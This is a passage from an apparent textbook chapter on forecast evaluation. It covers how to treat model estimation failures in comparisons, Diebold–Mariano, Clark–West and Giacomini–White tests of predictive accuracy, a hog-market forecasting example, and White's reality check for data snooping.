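Dropping the origins where one model failed can reverse the ranking of two models that never failed. Suppose a third model, C, has an MSPE of 1.2 in the calm origins and 3 in the turbulent ones, and that neither B nor C ever fails. Over all 100 origins, C's MSPE is 1.38, below B's 1.8. If the forecaster drops the ten turbulent origins because A failed there, C's MSPE becomes 1.2 and B's becomes 1.0.

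Pawel and colleagues found a similar effect when they reanalysed a simulation of seven methods for combining the results of several studies. In one setting, two of the methods failed 77 per cent of the time. The standard method never failed, and it gave false positives about 2 per cent of the time, below its intended 5 per cent. When they dropped every repetition in which any method had failed, the standard method's false positive rate rose to about 7 per cent, above the intended level. The two methods that failed needed some statistically significant studies, so the remaining repetitions were those in which chance had produced misleading results.

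The forecast origins at which estimation fails are likely to be unusual. A structural break or a burst of volatility makes the likelihood harder to maximize, but it also separates robust models from fragile ones. Dropping these origins for every model removes some of the most informative quarters in the sample.

### Filling the gaps

If a search fails, it should first be run again from other starting values, since it may have missed a good estimate. When several runs converge, the forecaster should keep the one with the highest likelihood on the estimation sample, never the one with the best later forecasts. Pawel and colleagues warn that adjusting one method until it converges, while leaving the others alone, may give it an unfair advantage, and extra runs can do the same. Using the same number of starting points for every model that needs a search, at every origin, avoids most of this problem.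 Starting each search from the previous origin's estimates is faster, but a search that finds a poor local optimum at quarter 120 may stay there until quarter 199.

If new starting values don't help, the forecaster can keep the model's last valid estimates and apply them to the current data. The model then behaves as if it were re-estimated less often, which is a normal way to run an expensive model. The cost is usually small, since adding one more quarter to 120 barely reduces a VAR(4)'s estimation error. The danger is that a model may fail because the economy has changed, in which case the old coefficients are out of date just when they matter most. If the failures continue for several years, the model is effectively on a fixed scheme. A limit of perhaps four quarters, followed by a simpler model, would prevent that. (The method is also no use if the model fails at the very first origin.)

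For studies meant to guide users, Wünsch and colleagues recommend falling back on a simpler model. They argue that someone whose model fails will use another one, so the study should evaluate the whole procedure of using model A if it produces a result and a named alternative otherwise. Every procedure then has a forecast at every origin, and the comparison covers all the data. The alternative should be one that A's users would plausibly choose. A forecaster with an elaborate state-space model might try a VAR next, and someone with a VARMA might keep the model but estimate it with a method that needs less computation, such as two-stage least squares.

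The choice of fallback affects the result. If A's fallback is B, the two have identical errors at the ten turbulent origins, so dropping those origins would give the same ranking. In the example, A's MSPE would be 1.89 against B's 1.80. That comparison shows whether it is worth trying A before resorting to B. A fallback also penalises A for failing, so the result no longer describes A alone. Pawel and colleagues note that A could rank below B because of the fallback's errors even if A is more accurate whenever both converge.

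Wünsch and colleagues illustrate the benefit by comparing five ways of estimating an odds ratio, a measure of association between two yes-or-no variables, on 100,000 simulated data sets in each of four settings. Three of the methods failed when some combination of the two variables never occurred. Even where that happened in just over 1 per cent of data sets, the methods' ranks depended on whether the researchers dropped those data sets for only the failing methods or for all of them. When they used a fallback for the failures, the order of the two leading methods was the same in all four settings.

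Assigning a penalty is simpler, but its size is arbitrary because squared error, unlike classification accuracy, has no worst possible value. Wünsch and colleagues object to filling gaps with invented scores of any kind. Unlike an unrecorded survey answer, the forecast of a model that cannot converge does not exist, so there is nothing to estimate and the failure is itself the result.

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much such choices matter. They ranked 13 methods of predicting patient survival, using results on 18 data sets. They did this in 288 ways, varying the choice of data sets, the accuracy measure, the method of averaging and the treatment of failures. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and another four came second at least once.

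They compared four treatments of failures. The first used the method's average over its successful runs, and the second used the score of a random prediction. The third used the average if fewer than 20 per cent of the runs had failed and the random score otherwise. The fourth moved the average towards the random score in proportion to the failure rate. Their main accuracy measure is 0 for a perfect prediction and 0.25 for a random one, so under the fourth treatment a method that averaged 0.15 when it worked would get 0.16 if it failed 10 per cent of the time and 0.19 if it failed 40 per cent of the time. Changing only the treatment moved the rankings less than changing the data sets or the accuracy measure did, and in some settings it made no difference. The 100-origin case is more extreme than theirs because all the failures fall in the quarters with the largest errors.

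Time limits need a separate rule, because the researcher sets the limit and the model might have produced a forecast with more time. A model that takes seven hours to estimate takes over three weeks to run for 80 origins, but someone using it needs only one estimate a quarter and can easily wait. Wünsch and colleagues suggest running such a model on a random subset of the data sets, chosen before anyone knows which ones it is slow on. In a rolling-origin comparison, the equivalent is to re-estimate the model once a year, on dates fixed in advance.

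### What benchmarks and forecasting software do

Large forecasting benchmarks tend to replace a failed model with a simple one. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compares pretrained and classical models on 100 forecasting tasks. If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, it gets the score of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season in the previous cycle. The benchmark also reports each model's number of failures beside its score. For example, an ensemble of statistical models failed on four tasks, and its overall score was 20.7 per cent better than the seasonal naive forecast's. Leaving out those four tasks would raise that to about 21.5 per cent, so the replacement made little difference.

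Shchur and colleagues also explain why they don't drop tasks. They were dealing with tasks that a pretrained model had already seen in training, but the argument applies equally to failures. Dropping a task for one model leaves the models scored on different tasks, and dropping it for all of them could gradually shrink the benchmark as new models are added. They replace the affected scores instead. When they tried dropping the tasks, the order of the models did not change.

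Their benchmark also limits the effect of absurd forecasts. It caps each model's error at 100 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, then takes a geometric mean over the tasks. A single task at the cap raises the average by a factor of $100^{1/100}$, or about 5 per cent. The drawback is that a model that occasionally produces absurd forecasts will look only slightly worse than one that never does.

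*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which tests language models as forecasters, has a similar rule. If a model's list of probabilities is unusable, the benchmark assigns equal probability to every outcome and still counts the case as a failure. Doing both seems right, since the score covers every case and the reader can see how often the model failed.

Forecasting software makes fallbacks easy to use. A StatsForecast developer explained in a support thread with Guo (2022) that users can name a safer model, such as one that forecasts no change, for the library to fit whenever the main model fails. sktime's *FallbackForecaster* tries a list of models in order until one succeeds. It warns about failures only if the user switches warnings on, so a forecaster could score 80 forecasts as the VARMA's without knowing that a random walk had produced 15 of them. A comparison should record which model produced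 each forecast.

Automatic model selection can cause the same confusion without a convergence failure. Ebrahim and colleagues gave an automatic exponential smoothing method 24 months of data from a seasonal exponential smoothing process. For every series, the method chose a model with no seasonal pattern. Its average scaled error was 3.03, compared with 1.14 for repeating the previous year's values.

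### The effect on BIC

A failed search also distorts BIC, because BIC includes minus twice the maximised log-likelihood. If the search stops 8 log-likelihood units below the maximum, BIC is 16 too high.

Stopping the search short of the maximum can change the choice of model. With three series and 200 quarters of data, a VARMA(1,1) has nine more coefficients than a VAR(1), which add 9 × log 200, or 47.7, to its BIC. If the VARMA's maximised log-likelihood is 30 higher than the VAR's, its BIC is 60 − 47.7 = 12.3 lower, so the forecaster would choose it. But if the search for the VARMA stops 8 units short of its maximum log-likelihood, the advantage is only 22, and its BIC is 3.7 higher than the VAR's. The forecaster would then conclude that the past shocks were not worth including, although a better search would have shown the opposite.

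The error nearly always makes the models that are hardest to estimate look worse than they are. Exceptions include models whose shocks come from a mixture of normal distributions. Their likelihood can grow without limit as the variance of one component shrinks to zero around a single observation, so a search that fails this way gives a BIC that is far too low.

A model's maximized log-likelihood can't be lower than that of a model nested within it, so if the VARMA's is lower than the VAR(1)'s, the search has failed. Starting the VARMA's search at the VAR's estimates prevents a lower value, as long as the algorithm accepts only steps that raise the likelihood, although the search can still stop short of the maximum.

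The effect is harder to notice when software uses BIC to choose among models at every origin. If a candidate's search stalls, its BIC is high and the software rejects it, leaving no gap in the forecasts. The procedure then chooses smaller models more often than it should. A BIC computed once on the full sample doesn't reflect failures at earlier origins. A model that failed at 10 of 80 earlier origins may converge easily on all 200 quarters.

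### What to report

A comparison should report the number of failures for each model at each origin and horizon. The counts by origin show whether failures cluster in turbulent periods, where they matter most. With iterated forecasts, one failed estimation removes the forecasts at all eight horizons, whereas direct regressions can fail at one horizon and work at the others. A forecast with an explosive root may be acceptable one quarter ahead but absurd at eight. If nothing failed, Pawel and colleagues recommend stating that too, because readers otherwise can't tell whether there were no failures or they went unreported.

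As with the split, the forecaster should fix the rule for failures before seeing any errors. In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023) list trying different exclusion and replacement rules until a favoured method wins as a questionable practice. The forecaster can easily find a plausible justification for the winning rule afterwards. In the 100-origin case, someone who preferred A could defend dropping its missing forecasts by arguing that the study should use every forecast that exists.

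A rule for failures nobody has seen is hard to write, so Wünsch and colleagues suggest a pilot on perhaps a fifth of the data. In the 200-quarter design, the development origins from quarter 80 to 119 could serve as the pilot. The forecaster would learn which models fail there and why, choose the number of starting values, the checks and the fallback, and then not change them. If an unforeseen failure forces a change later, the report should describe both the original rule and the change.

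Scoring the models under a second rule shows how much the choice of rule affects the results. For researchers short of time, Wünsch and colleagues suggest reporting scores with the failed cases dropped only for the model that failed, scores with those cases dropped for every model, and the failure rates. For a forecast comparison, it would be more useful to make a fallback forecast the main rule and scoring on common origins, where every model converged, the second. The fallback results describe what a user would have experienced over the whole period, and the common-origin results describe how accurate the models are when they all work. If the two rules rank the models differently, the table should include both rankings and the dates of the failures.

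## Is the gap between two models larger than chance would produce?

In an example from Diebold, forecasts of American inflation from a survey of professionals have an MSPE of 1.80, and forecasts from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds have an MSPE of 1.92. The surveys did better in this sample, but the gap of 0.12 could be due to chance. In 1995 Diebold and Roberto Mariano published what has become the standard test. It compares the gap with the variation that chance alone would produce if the two sets of forecasts were equally accurate in the long run.

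### The Diebold–Mariano test

The test uses the loss differential, which is the difference between the two forecasts' losses for the same origin and horizon. With squared errors it is $d_t = e_{1,t}^2 - e_{2,t}^2$. If forecast 1 comes from the bonds and forecast 2 from the surveys, a positive value means that the surveys were closer in that quarter. The average over all $P$ forecasts is $\bar d = 0.12$. The test statistic divides this average by its estimated standard error:

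$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\omega/\sqrt{P}}, \qquad \hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j .$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differentials and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differentials $j$ periods apart. If the expected differential is zero, the statistic has approximately a standard normal distribution in large samples. A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level therefore rejects equal accuracy when the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

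Suppose the models forecast one quarter ahead from 80 origins, and the differentials have a standard deviation of 0.9. The standard error is 0.9/√80, or 0.101, and the statistic is 1.19. Two equally accurate models would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 23 per cent of the time.

The test is much more powerful when it uses the loss differentials than when it treats the two MSPEs as separate estimates. Most of the error comes from shocks that neither forecast could foresee, and these largely cancel when the forecaster subtracts one loss from the other in the same quarter. If the errors are normal, each forecast's squared errors have a standard deviation of about 2.6, so the same calculation for two unrelated sets of errors would give a statistic of only 0.29.

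Forecasts made four quarters ahead overlap, which usually makes nearby loss differentials correlated. Suppose the correlations are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for differentials one, two and three quarters apart. Then $\hat\omega^2$ is 0.81 × (1 + 2 × 1.0) = 2.43, three times the variance of a single differential. The standard error rises to 0.174 and the statistic falls to 0.69. The 80 forecasts provide about as much evidence as 27 independent ones.

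The formula stops at $h-1$ because forecasts made $h$ or more periods apart don't overlap. The errors of a model with too few lags can stay correlated for longer, and so can squared errors when turbulent quarters come in clusters. In either case the formula needs more covariances.

### Small samples

The normal approximation makes the test reject too often when there are few forecasts. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, describe as now routine. It multiplies the statistic by

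$$\sqrt{\frac{P + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

and takes the critical value from Student's t distribution with $P-1$ degrees of freedom. With 80 forecasts and a horizon of four, the factor is 0.956, so the statistic falls from 0.69 to 0.66 and the critical value rises from 1.96 to 1.99. With 16 forecasts, the factor is 0.78 and the critical value 2.13, which makes a significant result much harder to get.

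The correction doesn't help when the estimated variance is negative, which can happen when some of the estimated covariances are negative. If the correlations in a short sample were −0.4, −0.2 and 0, the sum would be 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, and the statistic could not be computed. This is more common in small samples than Diebold and Mariano expected. In simulations by Harvey and colleagues, it happened about 20 per cent of the time with 16 forecasts six periods ahead and more than 40 per cent of the time with eight forecasts, but rarely with 64. Their paper lists four studies that ran the test on similarly small samples, with fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six or more.

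Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero. This makes the statistic infinite, so a two-sided test always rejects equal accuracy in such cases. With eight forecasts six periods ahead, that rule alone would wrongly reject equal accuracy more than 40 per cent of the time.

Another solution is the Bartlett estimate, which gives less weight to covariances at longer distances and cannot be negative. In the four-quarter example its weights are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the variance is 2.25 times that of a single differential instead of 3 times, and the statistic is 0.80 instead of 0.69. The Bartlett estimate therefore overstates the evidence in this case. Harvey and colleagues got the best results at longer horizons from a test by Coroneo and Iacone. That test estimates the variance from the slowest cycles in the differentials and uses higher critical values to allow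 for the small number of cycles.

### When the gap changes over time

The forecasts can come from any source. The test assumes only that the mean, variance and autocovariances of the differentials are constant over time, and that the variance is positive and finite. A forecaster can check the first assumption by plotting the differentials and looking for trends or breaks.

The calculation is also equivalent to regressing the differentials on a constant, with standard errors that allow for autocorrelation. Diebold points out that the regression can include other variables. A recession indicator, for instance, would show whether the surveys' advantage depends on the state of the economy.

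A shift in the average gap makes the test weaker. Suppose the surveys were better by 0.50 in the first 40 quarters and worse by 0.26 in the last 40. The average is still 0.12, but the differentials are now 0.38 higher in the first half and 0.38 lower in the second. In the four-quarter example, this raises $\hat\omega^2$ from 2.43 to about 3.4. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) avoid this by subtracting a local average from the differentials before estimating the variance. Their test still concerns the average gap over the whole period, so a forecaster in this position should probably worry more about the reversal than about the average.

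For a group of series, the forecaster can run one test instead of one per series by computing the weighted loss $e'We$ at each origin and testing the difference between the two models' losses. This test doesn't work directly for the geometric mean of relative MSPEs, because that measure is not an average of period-by-period losses. Researchers usually test each series separately, and Clark and McCracken leave further development of tests for whole systems of series to future research.

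### Why larger models look worse than they should

Comparing a VAR with the separate autoregressions nested within it creates another problem. If lags of the other series are useless, their true coefficients are zero. With the true coefficients, both models would make identical forecasts, so every loss differential would be zero. The estimated models differ only through estimation error, which shrinks as the estimation sample grows. The average differential and its standard error both shrink towards zero, and their ratio does not follow a normal distribution.

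The average is also off-centre. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, show why with a little algebra. Let $\hat y_1$ be the small model's forecast and $\hat y_2$ the large model's. Then

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 = -2e_1(\hat y_1 - \hat y_2) - (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2)^2 .$$

If the extra terms are useless, the small model's error should be unrelated to the difference between the forecasts, so the first term averages roughly zero. The second term is never positive, so on average the large model's MSPE is higher by the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. In the 200-quarter example with a first origin at 120, this squared difference accounts for all of the VAR(4)'s disadvantage of about 7 per cent of the shock variance.

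Clark and West's adjustment adds the squared difference back:

$$\hat f_t = e_{1,t}^2 - \left[e_{2,t}^2 - (\hat y_{1,t} - \hat y_{2,t})^2\right].$$

The forecaster averages $\hat f_t$ over the evaluation period and divides the average by its standard error, as in the Diebold–Mariano test. The test is one-sided because the question is whether the larger model is better. The forecaster rejects equal accuracy at the 10 per cent level if the statistic exceeds 1.282, and at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds 1.645.

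The adjusted statistic isn't exactly normal either, but the usual critical values seem to be close enough, if slightly cautious. Clark and West have no formal proof of this and rely on 400 computed distributions for each of two estimation schemes, expanding and rolling, covering up to 20 extra predictors and a wide range of sample splits. The 10 per cent critical value was at or below the usual 1.282 in all but four cases, all with rolling windows, where it was 1.29. They also ran 48 sets of simulations of one-step forecasts in which the extra terms were useless, so a 10 per cent test should have found the larger model better in 10 per cent of samples. The adjusted test did so in a median of about 8 per cent of samples, and always in between 5 and 10 per cent. The median for the unadjusted test was less than 1 per cent.

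The adjustment can produce a seemingly paradoxical result, in which the test favours the larger model although its forecasts were worse. Suppose that over 80 origins the small model's MSPE is 1.00 and the VAR's is 1.01, the mean squared difference between their forecasts is 0.16, and $\hat f_t$ has a standard deviation of 0.8. The average of $\hat f_t$ is 1.00 − (1.01 − 0.16) = 0.15, and the statistic is 1.68, so the test favours the VAR at the 5 per cent level.

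These findings are compatible, because the adjusted statistic also measures whether combining the forecasts would help. $\hat f_t$ equals $2e_1(e_1 - e_2)$, which tests for forecast encompassing are based on. One forecast encompasses another if mixing in some of the other wouldn't reduce its MSPE. In this example, the best mixture in hindsight gives the VAR a weight of 0.47 and has an MSPE of 0.965, lower than either model's. The VAR's extra terms contain useful information, but estimation error keeps it from forecasting better on its own.

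### Simulations of VARs against autoregressions

Clark and McCracken tested both approaches on artificial data resembling US output growth, inflation and short-term interest rates. For each design, they generated 2,000 samples and compared iterated forecasts from a VAR(4) with forecasts from separate AR(4)s. They first estimated the models on 80 quarters, then on expanding samples. All tests were one-sided, at the 10 per cent level.

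In one set of experiments the AR(4)s were the true models, so the VAR's extra terms were useless. With 120 forecast origins and normal critical values, the Diebold–Mariano test favoured the VAR in 0 to 3.8 per cent of samples, depending on the series and horizon. The adjusted test favoured it in 8.4 to 11.1 per cent, close to the intended 10. With only 40 origins, the adjusted test favoured the VAR too often, in 10.5 to 15.4 per cent of samples.

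In another set of samples, the VAR was the true model. The table gives the share of these samples in which each test favoured the VAR's inflation forecasts, with 80 forecast origins.

| Test | Critical values | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano | Normal | 29.4% | 20.2% |
| Diebold–Mariano | Bootstrap | 84.1% | 53.1% |
| Adjusted | Normal | 92.8% | 66.6% |
| Adjusted | Bootstrap | 92.8% | 64.2% |

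For the bootstrap, Clark and McCracken generated 499 artificial histories from the estimated autoregressions, in which the other series have no influence. They repeated the whole forecasting exercise on each history and took the critical value from the resulting statistics. Useless extra terms in the VAR push the Diebold–Mariano statistic below zero, so the bootstrap critical value is lower than the normal one, and a small advantage for the VAR can be significant. A real advantage is still harder to detect at longer horizons. A related bootstrap test favoured the VAR in 82.6 per cent of samples one quarter ahead and 30.1 per cent eight quarters ahead.

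With 80 to 160 quarters of data, estimation error cancels much of the benefit of the VAR's extra terms, so its actual forecasts have a smaller advantage than its true coefficients would give. The low rates in the first row partly reflect that smaller advantage, so they don't by themselves show that the ordinary test with normal critical values is a bad one.

### Two kinds of equal accuracy

The difference between these tests comes from the hypothesis that each one is suited to. Let $f_1(\theta)$ and $f_2(\theta)$ be the two models' forecasts with coefficients $\theta$. One hypothesis concerns the true coefficients $\theta^*$ (or the best ones, if the model is wrong), and the other concerns the estimates $\hat\theta$ that the forecaster actually uses:

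$$E\left[(y - f_1(\theta_1^*))^2 - (y - f_2(\theta_2^*))^2\right] = 0,$$

$$E\left[(y - f_1(\hat\theta_1))^2 - (y - f_2(\hat\theta_2))^2\right] = 0.$$

A test of the gap can have one of two null hypotheses, equal accuracy in population or equal accuracy in the finite sample. For models that don't nest one another, Kenneth West showed in 1996 how to test equal accuracy in population with normal critical values. For nested models, the bootstrap and Clark and West's adjustment are both suitable.

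A test of accuracy with the true coefficients can favour a different model from a test of accuracy with estimated ones. If the VAR(4)'s extra terms reduce the error by 3 per cent of the shock variance, a good test of the first kind will favour it given enough data. With 200 quarters, though, the VAR(4) has about 5.5 per cent more estimation error, so the autoregressions are the better choice for now.

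*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2003) developed the main test for comparing the accuracy of forecasts with their coefficients as estimated. It compares forecasting methods, where a method includes the model, the estimation procedure and the choice of data. A VAR estimated on the last 80 quarters and the same VAR estimated on the last 120 are therefore different methods. If the economy is stable, both have the same true coefficients, so a test of true coefficients could not distinguish them, even though one may well forecast better.

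Their theory assumes a rolling window whose length stays fixed as the number of forecasts grows. Estimation error therefore never disappears, so the loss differentials keep a positive variance even when the models are nested, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic again has a normal distribution. The theory also covers shrinkage and other estimation methods that earlier results excluded.

Giacomini and White test whether the forecaster could have predicted, from information available at the time, which method would do better. Their test formalizes the idea of adding a recession indicator to the regression. It would find a difference between two methods with equal average accuracy if one were reliably better in recessions, and the forecaster could then switch between them.

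They applied their tests to monthly forecasts of eight American series, four of real activity and four of prices. The forecasts used 146 variables and were made 1, 6 and 12 months ahead. For the price series, they could not distinguish three methods of handling the many predictors from a simple autoregression. For real activity, Bayesian shrinkage seemed best. A step-by-step procedure for choosing predictors did badly for most series and horizons.

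The fixed window has drawbacks, but Clark and McCracken note that no theory justifies the test for VARs with expanding estimation. In their simulations, the test behaved similarly with fixed and expanding windows, which is mildly reassuring. But they couldn't find a simple way to generate data in which an estimated VAR and estimated autoregressions are exactly equally accurate, so they couldn't check the test's false-positive rate directly.

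A rolling window of 120 quarters also makes the VAR(4) look worse than it would if estimated on all 200, as the forecaster would do today. Its disadvantage from estimation error is about 9 per cent of the shock variance with 120 quarters, compared with 5.5 per cent with 200.

Zhu and Timmermann make a more fundamental criticism, as reported in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024). They showed that Giacomini and White's hypothesis is not valid with a rolling window unless observations further apart than the window length are independent. An autoregression doesn't meet that condition exactly, because the effect of each shock fades but never quite ends. The violation seems likely to be small when the window is long and shocks fade quickly.

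For nested models, Clark and McCracken (2009) instead assume that the extra coefficients are nonzero but small enough that the two models should forecast equally well in a sample of the available size, and they find critical values by bootstrap. This matches the forecaster's problem closely, but the theory covers only direct forecasts from linear models estimated by least squares, not the iterated forecasts that most VAR users make.

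### Models that might overlap

Sometimes a forecaster can't tell whether the nested-model problem applies. Suppose one VAR adds the oil price to a common set of series and another adds the exchange rate. Neither model contains the other, but if neither addition helps, both reduce to the same forecast at the true coefficients. The loss differentials then again have no variance, and the ordinary theory fails. Econometricians call such models overlapping.

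Corradi and colleagues solve this by adding random noise to the test. They draw a standard normal number $\epsilon_t$ for each forecast and compute

$$\frac{\frac{1}{\sqrt P}\sum d_t + \eta\,\frac{1}{\sqrt P}\sum \epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2 + \eta^2\,\frac{1}{P}\sum \epsilon_t^2}},$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that shrinks as the sample grows. If the models really differ, the noise hardly matters. With $\hat\omega = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, it raises the denominator only from 0.9 to about 0.906. If the models overlap and $\hat\omega$ is close to zero, the noise dominates both parts, and their ratio is normal because the noise is. The same critical values therefore work in both cases. The hypothesis concerns true coefficients, and the theory allows expanding estimation.

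The drawback is that two researchers with the same data can get different results. If the models overlap, 5 per cent of researchers will reject equal accuracy at the 5 per cent level purely because of the random numbers they drew. Corradi and colleagues suggest repeating the test with several sets of random numbers and rejecting only if every repetition rejects. With three repetitions, false rejections for overlapping models become extremely rare, but the test is also less likely to detect small real differences.

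### A gap that is not significant

A statistic of 1.19 is not evidence that the surveys and the bonds are equally accurate. If the true gap were exactly 0.12, a two-sided 5 per cent test with 80 independent origins would have a power of only 22 per cent. With the same average and standard deviation, the statistic would reach 1.96 at about 216 independent origins, or 54 years of quarterly forecasts. Even then the power would be only 50 per cent, because the observed gap would be smaller than the true gap half the time. A power of 80 per cent would require about 440 origins. With the autocorrelations in the four-quarter example, the required numbers of origins triple.

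An interval for the relative MSPE is more informative than a verdict of significant or not. Let $r$ be the surveys' MSPE divided by the bonds', so $r$ = 1.80/1.92 = 0.94. In large samples, a 95 per cent interval is approximately

$$r \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat\omega_u}{\text{MSPE}_{\text{bonds}}\sqrt{P}}, \qquad u_t = e_{\text{survey},t}^2 - r\,e_{\text{bonds},t}^2,$$

where $\hat\omega_u^2$ is the same kind of variance estimate as before, computed from $u_t$. If $\hat\omega_u$ is also about 0.9, the interval runs from 0.83 to 1.04. The data are consistent with surveys that are 17 per cent more accurate than the bonds and with surveys that are 4 per cent less accurate. With the four-quarter autocorrelations, the interval widens to between 0.76 and 1.12.

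Before concluding that two forecasts are equally good for practical purposes, the forecaster should decide how small a difference is unimportant. If that is 5 per cent, the whole interval for the relative MSPE has to lie between 0.95 and 1.05. With the variability in this example, that would take about 340 independent origins even if the two MSPEs turned out identical. The interval also helps the forecaster avoid treating a significant difference as an important one. With several thousand daily forecasts, a relative MSPE of 0.98 can be highly significant but too close to 1 to matter.

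This interval applies to forecasts from the models as estimated, so it has the same limits as Giacomini and White's test. It is best justified with a rolling window. With an expanding window, it is a reasonable but unproven approximation. It should not replace Clark and West's test when the question is whether the extra terms contain any information. Diebold objects to using such tests to choose between models at all, because full-sample comparisons use more of the data.

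### Forecasting the hog market

The American hog market has been a test case for multivariate models since the statistician Maurice Quenouille studied it in the 1950s. His annual data cover hog numbers, hog prices, corn prices, corn supply and farm wages. Wang and Bessler (2004), in *Forecasting performance of multivariate time series models with full and reduced rank*, estimated five models on data from 1867 to 1966: Quenouille's model, an unrestricted VAR, a reduced-rank regression, an index model and an error-correction model. They then compared the models' forecasts for 1967 to 2000, made one to four years ahead.

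A reduced-rank model limits the number of coefficients by assuming that a few weighted combinations of the past values contain everything useful for forecasting. A VAR(1) for five series has 25 coefficients on the past values. The reduced-rank version has 9 free coefficients with one combination and 16 with two. The error-correction model uses the same idea for its long-run relationships.

The error-correction model forecast best at all four horizons, but most of the differences between the models were not statistically significant, and no model encompassed the others at every horizon.

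The test had little chance of finding differences because there were so few forecasts. There are 34 one year ahead and at most 31 four years ahead if the first origin is 1966. With the small-sample correction, a one-year-ahead gap has to be about 0.35 standard deviations of the loss differential to be significant. Four years ahead, with the autocorrelations assumed earlier, it has to be about 0.72. The gap between the surveys and the bonds was 0.13 standard deviations, and a gap of that size between two hog models would have been significant only about one time in eight at one year ahead.

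Because the horizons overlap, the error-correction model's four first places are also weaker evidence than they seem. A few significant differences between models would not prove much either, since five models make ten pairs at each horizon and some pairs will differ by chance.

The formal theory is also less certain for series that drift without returning to a mean, and Clark and McCracken found almost no results on testing forecasts of them. Diebold is less concerned, because a drift that affects both models' losses can cancel in the difference between them. A plot of the loss differentials would show whether it does for the hog data.

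Wang and Bessler's results still give a forecaster some reason to choose the error-correction model, which had the best record and is only slightly harder to estimate than a VAR. They do not show that the other four models are worse by any particular amount. Since no model consistently encompassed the rest, a combination of two or three might well have forecast better than the error-correction model alone.

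## How misleading is the winner when many models, series and horizons are compared?

The hog-market study compared only five models, and many comparisons are much larger. Ten models, three series and eight horizons produce 240 MSPEs, and the lowest of them, on average, understates that model's expected error. A model can come first because it forecasts well or because its errors happened to be small in those quarters, and the winner has usually had some luck.

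### The size of the selection effect

Suppose ten models have the same expected MSPE, and each measured MSPE has an independent standard error of 5 per cent. The lowest of ten independent normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. The winner's measured MSPE will therefore, on average, be about 7.7 per cent too low and about 2.7 per cent below the runner-up's.

Independence is an extreme assumption, because models forecasting the same quarters face the same shocks. If the measured MSPEs all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, each one consists of a part common to every model and a part of its own. The common part cannot affect which model wins. With $m$ equally good models and a standard error of $s$, the winner's expected advantage is

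$$c_m\, s\,\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ independent standard normal draws. With $s$ at 5 per cent, this gives:

| Equally good models | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 11.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| 200 | 13.7% | 9.7% | 4.3% |

High correlations are common. The figures assumed earlier for the survey and bond forecasts of inflation imply a correlation of about 0.94. Even so, many published improvements are about 2 or 3 per cent. Trying several split points or window lengths has the same effect as trying several models.

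As with tuning, the forecaster can remove this bias by choosing the winner in an earlier development period and scoring it only on later origins. This shortens the evaluation period and so increases the standard error.

Testing each model against the benchmark doesn't solve the problem by itself. If one of the ten equally good models is the benchmark and the errors in the measured MSPEs are independent, the chance that at least one of the nine challengers passes a one-sided 5 per cent test is about 23 per cent.

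### White's reality check

Data snooping is using the same data more than once to choose a model or to test it. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) compares it to a newsletter scam. The scammer tells half of a long mailing list that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats this each week with only the people who received the correct prediction. If the list starts with 10,240 names, ten people will receive ten correct predictions in a row.

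White's reality check tests the null hypothesis that even the best model is no better than the benchmark. With nine models and 80 origins, it works as follows.

1. At each origin, subtract each model's loss from the benchmark's, so that a positive number favours the model. This gives a table with 80 rows and nine columns.
2. Average each column, take the largest average and multiply it by $\sqrt{80}$.
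3. Build an artificial table of 80 rows by sampling from the real one. Start at a random row. Each time, take the next row in order, except that with a small probability $q$ the sampling jumps to a new random row. The blocks of consecutive rows have an average length of about $1/q$.
4. Average each column of the artificial table, subtract the column's original average, take the largest result and multiply it by $\sqrt{80}$.
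5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a thousand times or more. The p-value is the share of these maxima that exceed the number from step 2.

With $\bar d_k$ for the average gain of model $k$, $\bar d_k^*$ for its average in an artificial table and $P$ for the number of origins, steps 2 and 4 compute

$$V = \max_k \sqrt{P}\,\bar d_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad V^* = \max_k \sqrt{P}\left(\bar d_k^* - \bar d_k\right).$$

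Subtracting the original averages gives the distribution that the maximum would have if every model were exactly as good as the benchmark. The *AFE Week 4 handout*, lecture slides that list the same algorithm, calls this assumption of equal performance the least favourable configuration.

Suppose the best of nine models has a test statistic of 2.0 against the benchmark. If it were the only model tested, its one-sided p-value would be 2.3 per cent. But if all nine models and the benchmark were equally good and their errors independent, the best of the nine would reach 2.0 about 12 per cent of the time, so the result is much weaker evidence than a p-value of 2.3 per cent.

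Sampling whole rows preserves the correlation between models, so testing nine near-copies of one VAR gives a p-value only slightly higher than testing one. The Bonferroni correction would multiply the p-value by nine. Row sampling also covers searches over series and horizons. With nine models, three series and eight horizons, the maximum is taken over 216 columns.

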